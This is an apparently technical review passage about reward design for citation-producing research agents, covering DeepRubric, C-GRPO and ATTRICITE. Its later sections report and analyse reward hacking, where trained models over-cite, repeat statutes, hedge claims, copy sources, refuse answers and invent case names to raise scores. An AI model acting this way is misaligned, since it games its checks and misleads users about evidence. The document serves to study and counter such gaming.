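DeepRubric cites about as well as DR Tulu after far less training. It used less GPU time partly because it searched a local copy of Wikipedia and a collection of papers instead of the live web, but it also needed only about a seventh as many rollouts. After fine-tuning on only 200 reports by GPT-5.1, DeepRubric had a citation precision of 83.9, compared with 65.3 for DR Tulu after fine-tuning on 16,000 attempts, mostly by GPT-5. The teacher models and prompts differed, so the number of examples isn't the only possible reason for the gap, but Shao and colleagues also found that using all of their fine-tuning data slightly lowered citation scores.

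The ablations change the rubrics but keep the same citation reward. After 75 steps, the full method scored 85.1 on ScholarQA-CSv2, with citation precision of 89.3 and recall of 72.1. The version with rubrics written from the question after a search scored 80.6, barely above the 79.5 from before reinforcement learning, so the citation reward alone doesn't guarantee a large gain in the overall score. The paper reports only the overall score for that version, so its citations may have improved while its content got worse.

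Three people compared each of 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system wrote which. They preferred DeepRubric's citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, and the other 12 were ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Citation accuracy of deployed agents

The measured citation accuracy of commercial agents varies considerably between independent tests, but OpenAI's Deep Research scored about the same in three of them. Its citation precision on ScholarQA-CSv2 was 77.4. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that Deep Research's accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* was 78%. In *ReportBench* (2025), where agents write academic surveys, 78.9% of Deep Research's cited statements matched their sources.

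Google's Gemini agent had a match rate of 72.9% in *ReportBench* but a citation accuracy of only 40.3% in *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public search and research tools. Perplexity's results vary even more between tests. *DeepResearch Bench* found its citations clearly more accurate than those of the OpenAI and Gemini agents, but their precision on ScholarQA-CSv2 was only 47.3. In *DeepTRACE*, 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's research reports lacked support, the worst result among the four agents the audit singled out as poor. Some of these differences may come from changes to the products between tests.

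Accuracy also has to be read alongside the number of citations. In *ReportBench*, Gemini's reports had 32 cited statements on average and OpenAI's had 10. At their match rates, a Gemini report contained about 24 well-cited statements and 9 badly cited ones, compared with 8 and 2 for OpenAI. A reader who wants leads to follow might prefer Gemini's reports, while one who won't check anything is safer with OpenAI's. A statement with a mismatched citation can still be true, and 95.8% of the statements that OpenAI's agent left uncited were correct.

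These tests can also miss invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that existing benchmarks for such agents check whether a source supports a claim but not whether its web address exists. DR Tulu's reward does check for invented sources, which is easy because the training program has a record of every snippet the model retrieved.

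## C-GRPO and ATTRICITE: citation rewards tied to a known answer

Unlike DR Tulu, most search agents train on questions with a short known answer. A judge model compares the agent's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to game, but it doesn't depend on how the agent reached the answer or what it cited.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a citation reward that counts only when the answer is right. (Zhang was also the first author of *LongCite*.) In *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the known answer is the paper that a scientist cited in a particular sentence.

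### A right answer without the evidence

One of Zhang and colleagues' training questions goes roughly like this. A charity raises money for three health organisations, including a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", on the site of a former religious college. The hospital's city is famous for stone buildings and was once a national capital. Its public transit connects to a bus depot near a major highway. A scenic stretch of that highway, beside an international river, later became a separate road. Who took over that road in the early 1970s?

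The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, in Ontario. An agent trained only on outcome rewards reached this answer from the last few clues. It found Highway 401 and the Thousand Islands Parkway, and the parkway's Wikipedia page named the commission. In its reasoning, the agent suggested that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, but it is Kingston. Its response named no city, charity, hospital or depot, yet would still earn the full reward because the answer is correct.

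This shortcut fails when the last clues don't identify the answer. A question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the same agent gave up and answered "American" instead of the correct "Australian", citing the Wikipedia page of David Ignatius, an American journalist and novelist. That citation would pass an ordinary support check because the page supports the sentence about Ignatius, but nothing connects him to the spy.

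### Checking the chain of facts

The remedy is called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts and gives a label to every name that the question hides. For the Ontario question, a simplified list might be:

| | Fact | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A charity raises money for three health organisations, including a hospital | charity, hospital |
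| 2 | The hospital's name suggests "God's guesthouse" | hospital |
| 3 | The hospital moved to the site of a former religious college in a city | hospital, city |
| 4 | The city has famous stone buildings and was once a capital | city |
| 5 | The city's public transit connects to a bus depot | city, depot |
| 6 | The depot gives access to a major highway | depot, highway |
| 7 | A scenic section of the highway became a separate road | highway, road |
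| 8 | Oversight of the road passed to the answer in the early 1970s | road, answer |

Each fact then has to pass three checks:

1. *Names.* The judge looks for every hidden name in the agent's final response. The agent above named only the highway, the road and the answer, so only facts 7 and 8 pass.
2. *Support.* A program collects everything the agent saw of the pages it cites. The judge fills in the names and decides whether these pages fully support the fact, for example that a section of Highway 401 became the Thousand Islands Parkway.
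3. *Connection.* Starting from the answer, a program moves to every supported fact that mentions it, then to the other names in those facts, and so on. Facts that it can't reach don't count.

The rubric reward is the share of facts that pass all three checks. If the judge accepts only facts 7 and 8 out of eight, the agent gets 2/8 = 0.25. An agent trained with CaRR took 41 rounds instead of 21, but it named everything on the list and gave citations throughout, so it could earn up to 1. The names don't have to match the ones used to build the question, so only the final answer has to be known in advance.

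The connection check makes some facts affect the reward far more than others. If only fact 1 lacks support, the reward is 7/8. If only fact 6 lacks support, nothing links the depot to the highway, so facts 1 to 5 drop out too and the reward is 2/8. The check stops an agent from earning reward by collecting true but unrelated facts, but it also lets one mistake by the judge remove most of the reward.

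### The mixed reward

Zhang and colleagues combine the two rewards in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO:

R = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group)

The outcome is 1 or 0, α is 0.3, and a group consists of eight attempts at the same question. If the best rubric reward in the group is 1, the formula gives:

| Final answer | Rubric reward | Mixed reward |
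|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Right | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.875 | 0 |

A lucky guess without evidence therefore still earns 0.7. It does worse than a well-supported answer only when both are in the same group. If just one of the eight attempts is right, its citations don't affect its advantage, which is √7 (about 2.65) whether its reward is 0.7 or 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight are right, the outcome reward cancels out and only the rubric rewards matter. With C-GRPO, the agent thus learns to cite mainly from questions it can already answer.

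### Accuracy on hard searches

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 832 successful attempts by GLM-4.6, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | BrowseComp, 64k tokens | BrowseComp, 128k | BrowseComp in Chinese, 128k | GAIA (general assistant tasks), 128k |
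|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuned | 7.7 | 14.1 | 16.6 | 46.0 |
| + outcome rewards | 12.9 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.1 |
| + C-GRPO | 13.9 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 50.2 |
| 30B, fine-tuned | 12.2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 50.8 |
| + outcome rewards | 16.0 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 51.1 |
| + C-GRPO | 17.9 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 56.3 |

Outcome rewards improved the 30B model's BrowseComp score within the limit used in training. With that limit doubled, the model scored 18.9, compared with 20.5 before reinforcement learning and 24.8 with C-GRPO. The drop was probably because outcome rewards taught the agent to stop early. Its number of tool calls kept falling during training, while with C-GRPO the number fell at first and then rose.

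A separate count covers the citations themselves. On a subset of BrowseComp with about ten facts per question, the 30B model's responses did as follows:

| 30B model | Pages cited | Facts with all names given | Also supported | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| + outcome rewards | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| + C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

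Among facts whose names appeared in the response, the cited pages supported 78% after fine-tuning, 71% after training on outcomes and 80% after C-GRPO. C-GRPO's main benefit was therefore avoiding the damage that outcome rewards do to citations, since it improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model. About half of the facts still failed at least one check. The model was also trained on these checks, so the small gain isn't independent evidence of better citations.

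The higher accuracy may depend on the training data. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same two base models on different questions and used C-GRPO as a baseline. C-GRPO scored higher than outcome rewards in eight of ten comparisons. On BrowseComp it was barely ahead, with 7.0 against 6.7 for the smaller model and 10.4 against 10.3 for the larger one. It led by three to five points on GAIA but trailed by two or more on one version of the xBench benchmark. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune C-GRPO, but their fine-tuned models also started out much weaker on BrowseComp.

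### Why wrong answers get no credit

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method from the 4B model and tested it on BrowseComp at 128k:

| Version | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| C-GRPO | 17.5 |
| Without the check for names | 16.5 |
| Without the connection check | 15.1 |
| Rubric credit for wrong answers too | 13.3 |

Without the connection check, agents learned to find things that fit individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers did more harm, leaving the model below its fine-tuned score of 14.1. Early in training, when right answers are rare, all eight attempts often fail. Outcome rewards then give every attempt an advantage of 0, but rubric credit gives positive advantages to the wrong attempts that satisfy the most facts, so training makes those attempts and their wrong answers more likely.

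Giving credit for a failed attempt can still be useful if the credit goes to the right step. Luo and colleagues' own method rewards each search step for the required facts it is the first to find, even when the final answer is wrong, though the wrong answer still counts against the attempt as a whole. This method beat outcome rewards in all ten comparisons, but by only about one point on BrowseComp. *STAMP* (2026) uses a more cautious method. It traces the supporting citations back to the searches that first found them and adjusts how much credit or blame each step gets, but never turns blame into credit. It gained two points on BrowseComp.

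The weight of the rubric reward, α, also matters. With α at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the 4B model scored 14.7, 13.0, 17.5 and 17.0 on BrowseComp. A weight of 0.3 was also best on the other three benchmarks, and 0.5 lowered GAIA from 50.2 to 42.4. The dip at 0.1 suggests that the scores are fairly noisy. Zhang and colleagues report this comparison on the same benchmarks as their main results, so choosing the best weight could slightly inflate C-GRPO's scores.

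### What the support check leaves out

The judge receives the text of all the cited pages together, followed by the list of facts. It never checks whether a particular citation supports the sentence it follows. An agent could cite the Kingston page for the highway and the highway page for the hospital and get the same reward, even though both citations would be wrong.

This could be fixed fairly easily. The reward uses only the judge's yes or no, but the judge's instructions already ask for the URLs of the pages that contain the evidence. A program could compare these with the URLs next to the relevant sentence.

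The judge also checks only the facts in the question, so the agent can write anything else that is false or badly cited, such as a wrong cause for Kingston's great fire, without penalty.

Pooling the pages creates an incentive to cite as many as possible, so the program reads at most 20 cited addresses. Unnecessary citations below that limit carry no penalty. The trained 30B model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it cited only about four pages per response.

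People checked the judge on ten attempts by the fine-tuned 30B model. It correctly assessed 97.7% of 128 hidden names and the support for 95.1% of 164 facts, with eight errors on the facts. That is good accuracy for single facts, but if the errors are independent, the judge will get at least one fact wrong in about 40% of ten-fact questions. The connection check can then turn one wrong rejection into a large loss of reward. The model also made these attempts before reinforcement learning, which may change the judge's error rates.

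Like most citation rewards, C-GRPO can give full credit to an agent that remembers the answer and looks up supporting pages afterwards. *Search-G1* (2026) addresses this by rewarding reliance on evidence only for questions that the model can't answer without searching. On other questions it rewards a direct answer.

### ATTRICITE: recovering the paper an author cited

Choi and colleagues use no judge models. They take a sentence from a published paper, hide its one citation, and have an agent search the Semantic Scholar index for the missing paper. The agent has five actions, including searching, reading a paper and choosing its final answer. It can choose only a paper that its searches returned, so it can't invent one. The search results exclude the paper that contains the sentence, since its bibliography would reveal the answer.

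The reward is 1 if the agent chooses the paper the author cited, and 0 otherwise. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 350 passages from computer-science papers published in 2024. This took about 26 GPU-hours, far less than the long-report systems needed. They tested the model on 299 passages from 2025 whose cited papers didn't appear in the 2024 data.

| Model | Right paper chosen | Right paper among the search results | Right choice when it was there |
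|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4% | 58.6% | 84.2% |
| ATTRICITE | 59.8% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% | 70.9% | 89.8% |

The gain of 10.4 points has a 95% interval of about 6 to 14 points, and most of it came from better searches. For example, one passage stated that a single direction inside a model controls its refusal of harmful requests. The untrained model ended up searching for the psychology of decisions, while ATTRICITE searched for the passage's distinctive words and found the paper at once. The improvement extended to 143 biomedical passages, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model without this training, still did much better on the computer-science test, at 72.0%.

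These figures would be lower for citations in general, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a simple query made from the passage's own words finds the cited paper among the top 20 results. Searching for the first eight content words and taking the top result already gets 35.5%. The researchers also didn't compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful searches, which might have worked equally well.

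ATTRICITE tested a small bonus of 0.1 whenever the right paper appeared in the search results, even if the agent then chose another. With 350 training passages, accuracy was 52.0% with the bonus and 59.8% without it. With 1,000 passages the difference disappeared, so this is weak evidence against partial credit, though it is consistent with C-GRPO's result.

### Is the author's choice the right target?

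An author's citation has advantages as a training signal. A person chose it before the model wrote anything, and a program can check whether the model cited the same paper without being affected by the model's wording. Sometimes the author's citation is clearly the only right answer. For example, a sentence that names AdaFuse, a method for combining several camera views, should cite the paper that introduced it. The untrained model instead chose a paper about a different method with the same name.

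But many sentences have more than one suitable source. Reviewers checked 100 of the test passages and found a plausible alternative for 15. This is probably an undercount, because ruling out alternatives requires knowing the literature very well. An agent that picks a plausible alternative gets a reward of 0, the same as for an irrelevant paper, and training makes both choices less likely.

In one case the alternative may even be better. One passage says FlashAttention uses GPU memory more efficiently, and its author cited the second FlashAttention paper. Both Qwen3-4B and ATTRICITE chose the first, which has "memory-efficient" in its title. Choi and colleagues count this as a genuine error because the passage cites a particular version, but a reader who wanted evidence for the claim might well prefer the first paper.

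In the same check, 68 of the cited papers directly supported the passage and five partly did. Another 20 gave background, six were only related, and one was unclear. For about a quarter of the passages, the reward therefore trains the model to find a paper that doesn't clearly support the claim. Such citations are normal in science, where authors also cite to give credit or point to related work, but finding them is a different skill from finding evidence.

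Authors' habits can also bias the signal. According to *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017), researchers tend to cite the first suitable paper they find, even when better ones exist, and a system judged against their choices cannot be shown to outperform them. Authors also miss papers, so *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers* (2024) collects omissions that peer reviewers pointed out. Such mistakes would mostly add noise if they were random, but a consistent preference for famous papers is worse because the model can learn it.

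The author's choice of citation is therefore a good target for finding the origin of a named method or result, but a poor one for finding the best evidence for a general claim. Accepting several papers as correct for each passage would help. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) builds such a dataset from review papers written by experts. Choi and colleagues regard recovering the cited paper as a first stage, to be followed by checks on whether a source supports the claim and on alternative sources.

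### Rewards for references that exist

A simpler reward depends only on whether a reference is real. DR Tulu gives partial credit for this. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews and rebuttals, is much stricter and gives the whole attempt a penalty of −1 if the reference list includes any paper the agent didn't retrieve.

To check references that a model cites from memory, a program has to look them up in a database. *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project by Goyal, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for medical references that such a lookup could confirm. The share of references that failed the lookup fell only from 85.5% to 76.7%. On one niche question, the model switched to famous papers that were real but off-topic. Databases can also be wrong. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a Google Scholar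 entry for a paper that doesn't exist.

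## How models game citation rewards

Goyal's medical model, which switched to citing real but off-topic papers, was *reward hacking*. This means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model can hack a citation reward by citing too much, making vague claims, copying and repeating, or saying too little. Researchers have seen some of these behaviors in models trained to cite. The evidence for the others comes from related rewards, such as those for factual accuracy, or from arithmetic alone.

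Most of the arithmetic below uses the reward from Huang and colleagues, which adds up ±0.2 for each sentence and ±0.2 for each citation. A sentence with one citation earns 0.4 if the passage supports it and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. If the chance of support is *p*, the sentence earns on average

0.4p − 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4(2p − 1)

### Citing more than a sentence needs

Suppose five retrieved passages all report that a drug cut relapses by 23%. A model that writes this and cites one passage earns 0.4. If it cites all five, it earns 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.2, because ALCE counts a passage as irrelevant only if it doesn't support the sentence on its own. The reward rises because it adds up the citations, whereas ALCE's own precision measure averages them and is 1 in both cases.

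An average can still favour over-citing when the model is uncertain which passage is right. Suppose exactly one of two passages supports a one-sentence answer, and the model assigns each a 50% probability. Citing one at random gives an average citation F1 of 0.5, since the score is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Citing both gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67. Under the summed reward, citing both gives 0.2, so it is the better choice unless the model assigns more than 75% probability to one passage.

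In *DR Tulu*, citing an extra snippet lowers the citation reward very little and can even raise it. If one of four cited identifiers is invented, adding four real but useless ones raises the share that exist from 75% to 87.5% and the reward by 0.05.

Over-citing has occurred in actual citation training. SelfCite's citations became 83% longer when its developers trained without length balancing. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could raise its reward for citing authentic statutes by repeating them, because the reward was the share of citations that were authentic. An answer that cites one real statute and one invented one has a share of 1/2, and citing the real one four more times raises it to 5/6.

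Rewarding the number of citations directly is even riskier. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a legal model this way without checking whether the cited cases existed. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. In one sample of the trained model's answers, a program found 12 case names, five of them "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed a format check that requires little more than two parties with at least three letters each.

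The simplest countermeasure is a cap, like C-GRPO's limit of 20 pages, but a model can still over-cite below the limit. With at most three citations per sentence, three duplicates still earn 0.8 instead of 0.4. A stricter rule could count a passage only if the sentence would lose its support without it. But when two passages are duplicates, neither is necessary, so neither would count, and the model would lose reward for giving a second source that the reader might want.

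Comparing the model's citations with a list of correct ones avoids this problem. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) rewards the model first for using the right format, then for citing only laws that were in its prompt, and finally for the F1 between its citations and the correct ones. Adding four wrong laws to the one correct citation lowers the F1 from 1 to 0.33. But this method requires knowing the correct citations in advance, which is rarely possible for questions about the open web.

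### Claims too vague to be wrong

Suppose a model could make any of these three claims about the drug:

| Claim | Chance that the cited passage supports it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| It cut relapses by 23% | 70% | 0.16 |
| It reduced relapses | 90% | 0.32 |
| It may help some patients | 98% | 0.38 |

The probabilities are invented, but they are in this order because a source that supports a claim also supports everything that follows from it. Weakening a claim therefore can't make it less likely to be supported. A more accurate rater wouldn't change this, because the vaguer claim is in fact better supported.

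Another gap in *DR Tulu*'s citation reward is that a claim that needs no citation gets full marks. A report with 39 such claims and one well-cited fact would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the maximum. With no citations, it would score only 0.6. A report with 40 specific, cited claims, of which 30 have full support and ten have partial support, would score 0.95. Only the other parts of the reward, mainly the rubric, make the second report score higher overall.

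The evidence that models can exploit vagueness comes from rewards and measures of factual accuracy. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested FActScore, which splits a text into claims and calculates the share that a source supports. Ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B scored 54.0%. After the researchers fine-tuned the same model to write obvious facts, such as that a footballer plays in a football league, it scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% after the same training. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and added trivial sentences. When they added enough, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

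Jiang and colleagues trained these models to write trivia on purpose, so their results don't show that a model would discover the trick by itself. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, come closer to testing that. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to write long factual answers without citations, using the reward

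F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × win

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number of those claims that web search results support. "Win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and the researchers tried several combinations of them. A different judge, GPT-4o, made the comparisons in the last column.

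| Reward | Claims that are supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

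The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the least popular answers. The model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the relevance term to precision and detail (with λ at 0.01) made the answers acceptable again but lowered precision by 7.4 points. Some of that precision had come from padding, so the real loss is smaller. A heavier weight on detail brought the problem back. Models produced all of these measurements, and the researchers did not have people check the answers.

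*CORE* filters out trivial claims. For biographies, it starts with statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists or is famous, and discards every claim that follows from them. This lowers the scores of Mistral's trivial biographies from 83.0% to 36.2% and GPT-2's from 82.2% to 0.7%, while Mistral's ordinary biographies lose only about four points. On medical questions, the scores of ordinary answers fall from 83.4% to 71.3%, so the filter can also penalize text that wasn't written to game the metric. Jiang and colleagues tested *CORE* on finished text, not as a training reward.

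None of these experiments measured hedging under a citation reward, so the claim that such a reward would teach a model to write "may" and "some" more often is still a prediction. This hedging would also be hard to correct, because a reward for informative claims would encourage the model to leave out "may" even when the source says only that a drug may help.

### Copying and repeating

Under the summed reward, each cited restatement of a fact adds another 0.4. A model could write that the drug cut relapses by 23%, that relapses fell by almost a quarter, and that patients on the drug relapsed less often, and receive 1.2 for one finding. It could also use restatements to offset missing content. Leaving out an expected fact lowers the correctness reward from +0.2 to −0.2, and one cited restatement makes up the difference.

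Averaging over sentences doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad an answer. If three of an answer's five sentences have support, its recall is 60%. Adding five restatements of the best-supported sentence raises recall to 80%, because eight of the ten sentences then have support.

Copying a source earns more reward than paraphrasing it because raters make mistakes. If a rater accepts 99% of copied sentences but only 85% of accurate paraphrases, a copied sentence earns an average reward of 0.39 and a paraphrase 0.28, although both are correct.

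Pham and colleagues report the clearest case of copying, but their reward measured support without requiring citation markers. There is less evidence for rewards that do score citations, because neither Huang and colleagues nor *DR Tulu* reported how much the trained model copied.

Repetition is less evident, since only one of Huang and colleagues' two versions wrote longer answers on ExpertQA. However, Jiang and colleagues found that repetition inflates FActScore scores. A Mistral model they fine-tuned to repeat easy facts scored 78.0%. GPT-2 reached only 35.4% this way, probably because a model must be able to produce a correct fact before it can repeat one.

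Copying may also explain why the 2023 search-engine audit by Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how useful people thought the answers were. They suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. The audit is weak evidence about rewards, because it covered only four engines and nothing is known about how their developers trained them. It does suggest that copying makes answers less useful to users.

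A program can detect repetition and copying with fairly little computation. *CORE* never counts both claims when one follows from the other, which lowers the score of the repetitive Mistral biographies from 78.0% to 21.9%. Pham and colleagues' method gives no reward for sentences that are mostly copied. This discourages copying even when exact wording is best, as with a legal definition or a dosage, and paraphrasing gives the model more chances to misstate the source.

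### Saying less, or declining to answer

Suppose a model has five sentences to offer, with these chances of support:

| Sentence | Chance of support | Contribution to the summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +0.36 |
| 2 | 90% | +0.32 |
| 3 | 85% | +0.28 |
| 4 | 60% | +0.08 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.08 |

If the reward is average recall, the full answer scores 0.74, the first three sentences score 0.90, and the first sentence alone scores 0.95, so the best strategy is to write one safe sentence. Under the summed reward, the model should drop only the fifth sentence, because any sentence with more than a 50% chance of support raises the expected total. Replacing the average with a sum therefore reduces the incentive to say too little, but it also encourages padding.

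A correctness reward also helps. A sentence that contains one expected fact receives 0.4 for correctness and 0.4(2p − 1) for its citation, a total of 0.8p. This is never negative, so the model has no reason to omit the fact. But the model also gains by stating expected facts that it probably can't support.

Pham and colleagues' model shortened its answers drastically. Chen and colleagues saw a milder effect when they fine-tuned Llama on whichever of ten answers had the highest factual precision. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning on precision alone, however, raised that number to 30.0. This may be because of the "+1" that their formula includes to avoid division by zero. With it, one correct claim scores only 1/2, while ten correct claims score 10/11.

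A model can also game a measure that covers only answered questions by declining to answer. Song and colleagues found that one model refused almost everything and still had a high citation F1. Declining doesn't automatically improve citations, though. In the search-engine audit, NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries and the other three engines declined fewer than 0.5%, but Liu and colleagues didn't find that engines that declined more had better scores.

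Sahoo and Shenk's legal model is the most extreme case of a model that stops answering. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 476 questions from 16 yes-or-no legal tasks. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and response length (0.3). It didn't depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether that answer was correct. On 320 test questions, the share of responses that ended with a clear "yes" or "no" fell from 0.900 to 0.109, and accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

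Sahoo and Shenk argue that the best strategy under such a reward is not to commit to an answer. The reward ignores the final "yes" or "no", so leaving it out doesn't lower the score, and short committed answers score lower than long evasive ones. That argument is sound, but the missing verdicts in the experiment also have a simpler explanation. The software cut off every response at 256 tokens, and the instructions put the verdict at the end. The reward kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. By the end of training, responses were reaching the limit, so many verdicts may simply have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this and say that a test with a higher limit would settle the question.

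The study used one model and one training run, and its reward counted citations without checking whether they supported the claims. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of rewarding the appearance of legal writing, but it is weak evidence about rewards that check each citation.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a bonus for correct answers, penalizing responses without a verdict by at least 0.5, putting the verdict first, and limiting the reward for length. These remedies are untested. A bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1, while the average response late in training earned about 1.0, so the bonus would have to be more than about 2 points to make a short correct answer competitive. The penalty would also apply when the model rightly says that the sources don't contain the answer.

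### Comparing the countermeasures

| Countermeasure | What it helps against | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on citations | Over-citing | Leaves room below the cap, and may exclude sources that a complex claim needs |
| Length balancing | Over-citing, or answers that shrink | Removes only the bias toward longer or shorter text |
| Informativeness or relevance term | Vague claims, padding, repetition | Needs another model, and may discourage justified caution |
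| Correctness gate | Well-cited wrong answers, declining | Needs a known answer, and gives no signal when every attempt is wrong |
| Negative rubrics | Copying, padding and other visible faults | Someone or something has to notice the fault first |
| Held-out judge | Detecting any of these | Doesn't change the reward, and may share the training judge's mistakes |

Length balancing worked well in SelfCite, where only the citations changed, but it was less effective for whole answers. Because more factual answers tend to be shorter, Chen and colleagues limited their DPO experiments to pairs of answers that differed in length by at most 10%. The trained model wrote slightly more supported claims than the original (25.7 against 23.5), so it didn't simply learn to be brief. But GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons, so matching the lengths did not solve the quality problem.

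Huang and colleagues add a correctness bonus to the reward, so a few more cited sentences can offset a missing fact. C-GRPO uses a correctness gate, which prevents good citations from making up for a wrong answer. But the gate and C-GRPO's connection check both need a known answer, so neither works for most long reports.

Another option is to use a reward only while it helps. Hu and colleagues trained a legal model with six auxiliary rewards, including one for authentic statutes, and switched them on one at a time. After a minimum period with each reward, they checked whether the model's best score on a separate set of questions was still improving. If the gain was too small, they retired the reward and returned the model to its best earlier version.

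This raised Qwen3-8B's average on a Chinese legal benchmark from 0.767 to 0.779, and its score for applying the right law from 0.667 to 0.689. The gains are small, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing over-citing. The method also throws away some training and needs a reliable score to decide when to stop.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check each answer against a rubric. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its training judge and calculated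 the share that all three frontier models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's errors as a grader looked tolerable before training and gave little indication of how far training would exploit them. On answers from the untrained model, it disagreed with the frontier models on 17% of medical criteria, and only 10% were wrong acceptances. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

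The judges' mistakes would matter for citations too. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. A second judge might therefore miss the same vague or half-supported claims as the first.

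Checking with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal based on the probabilities of the model being trained. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

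Other papers try to make the hacking easier to detect or harder to learn. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout*'s method leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faulty rubrics before training.

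Even an accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. When the three frontier models judged with the rubric, they chose the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the untrained one on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

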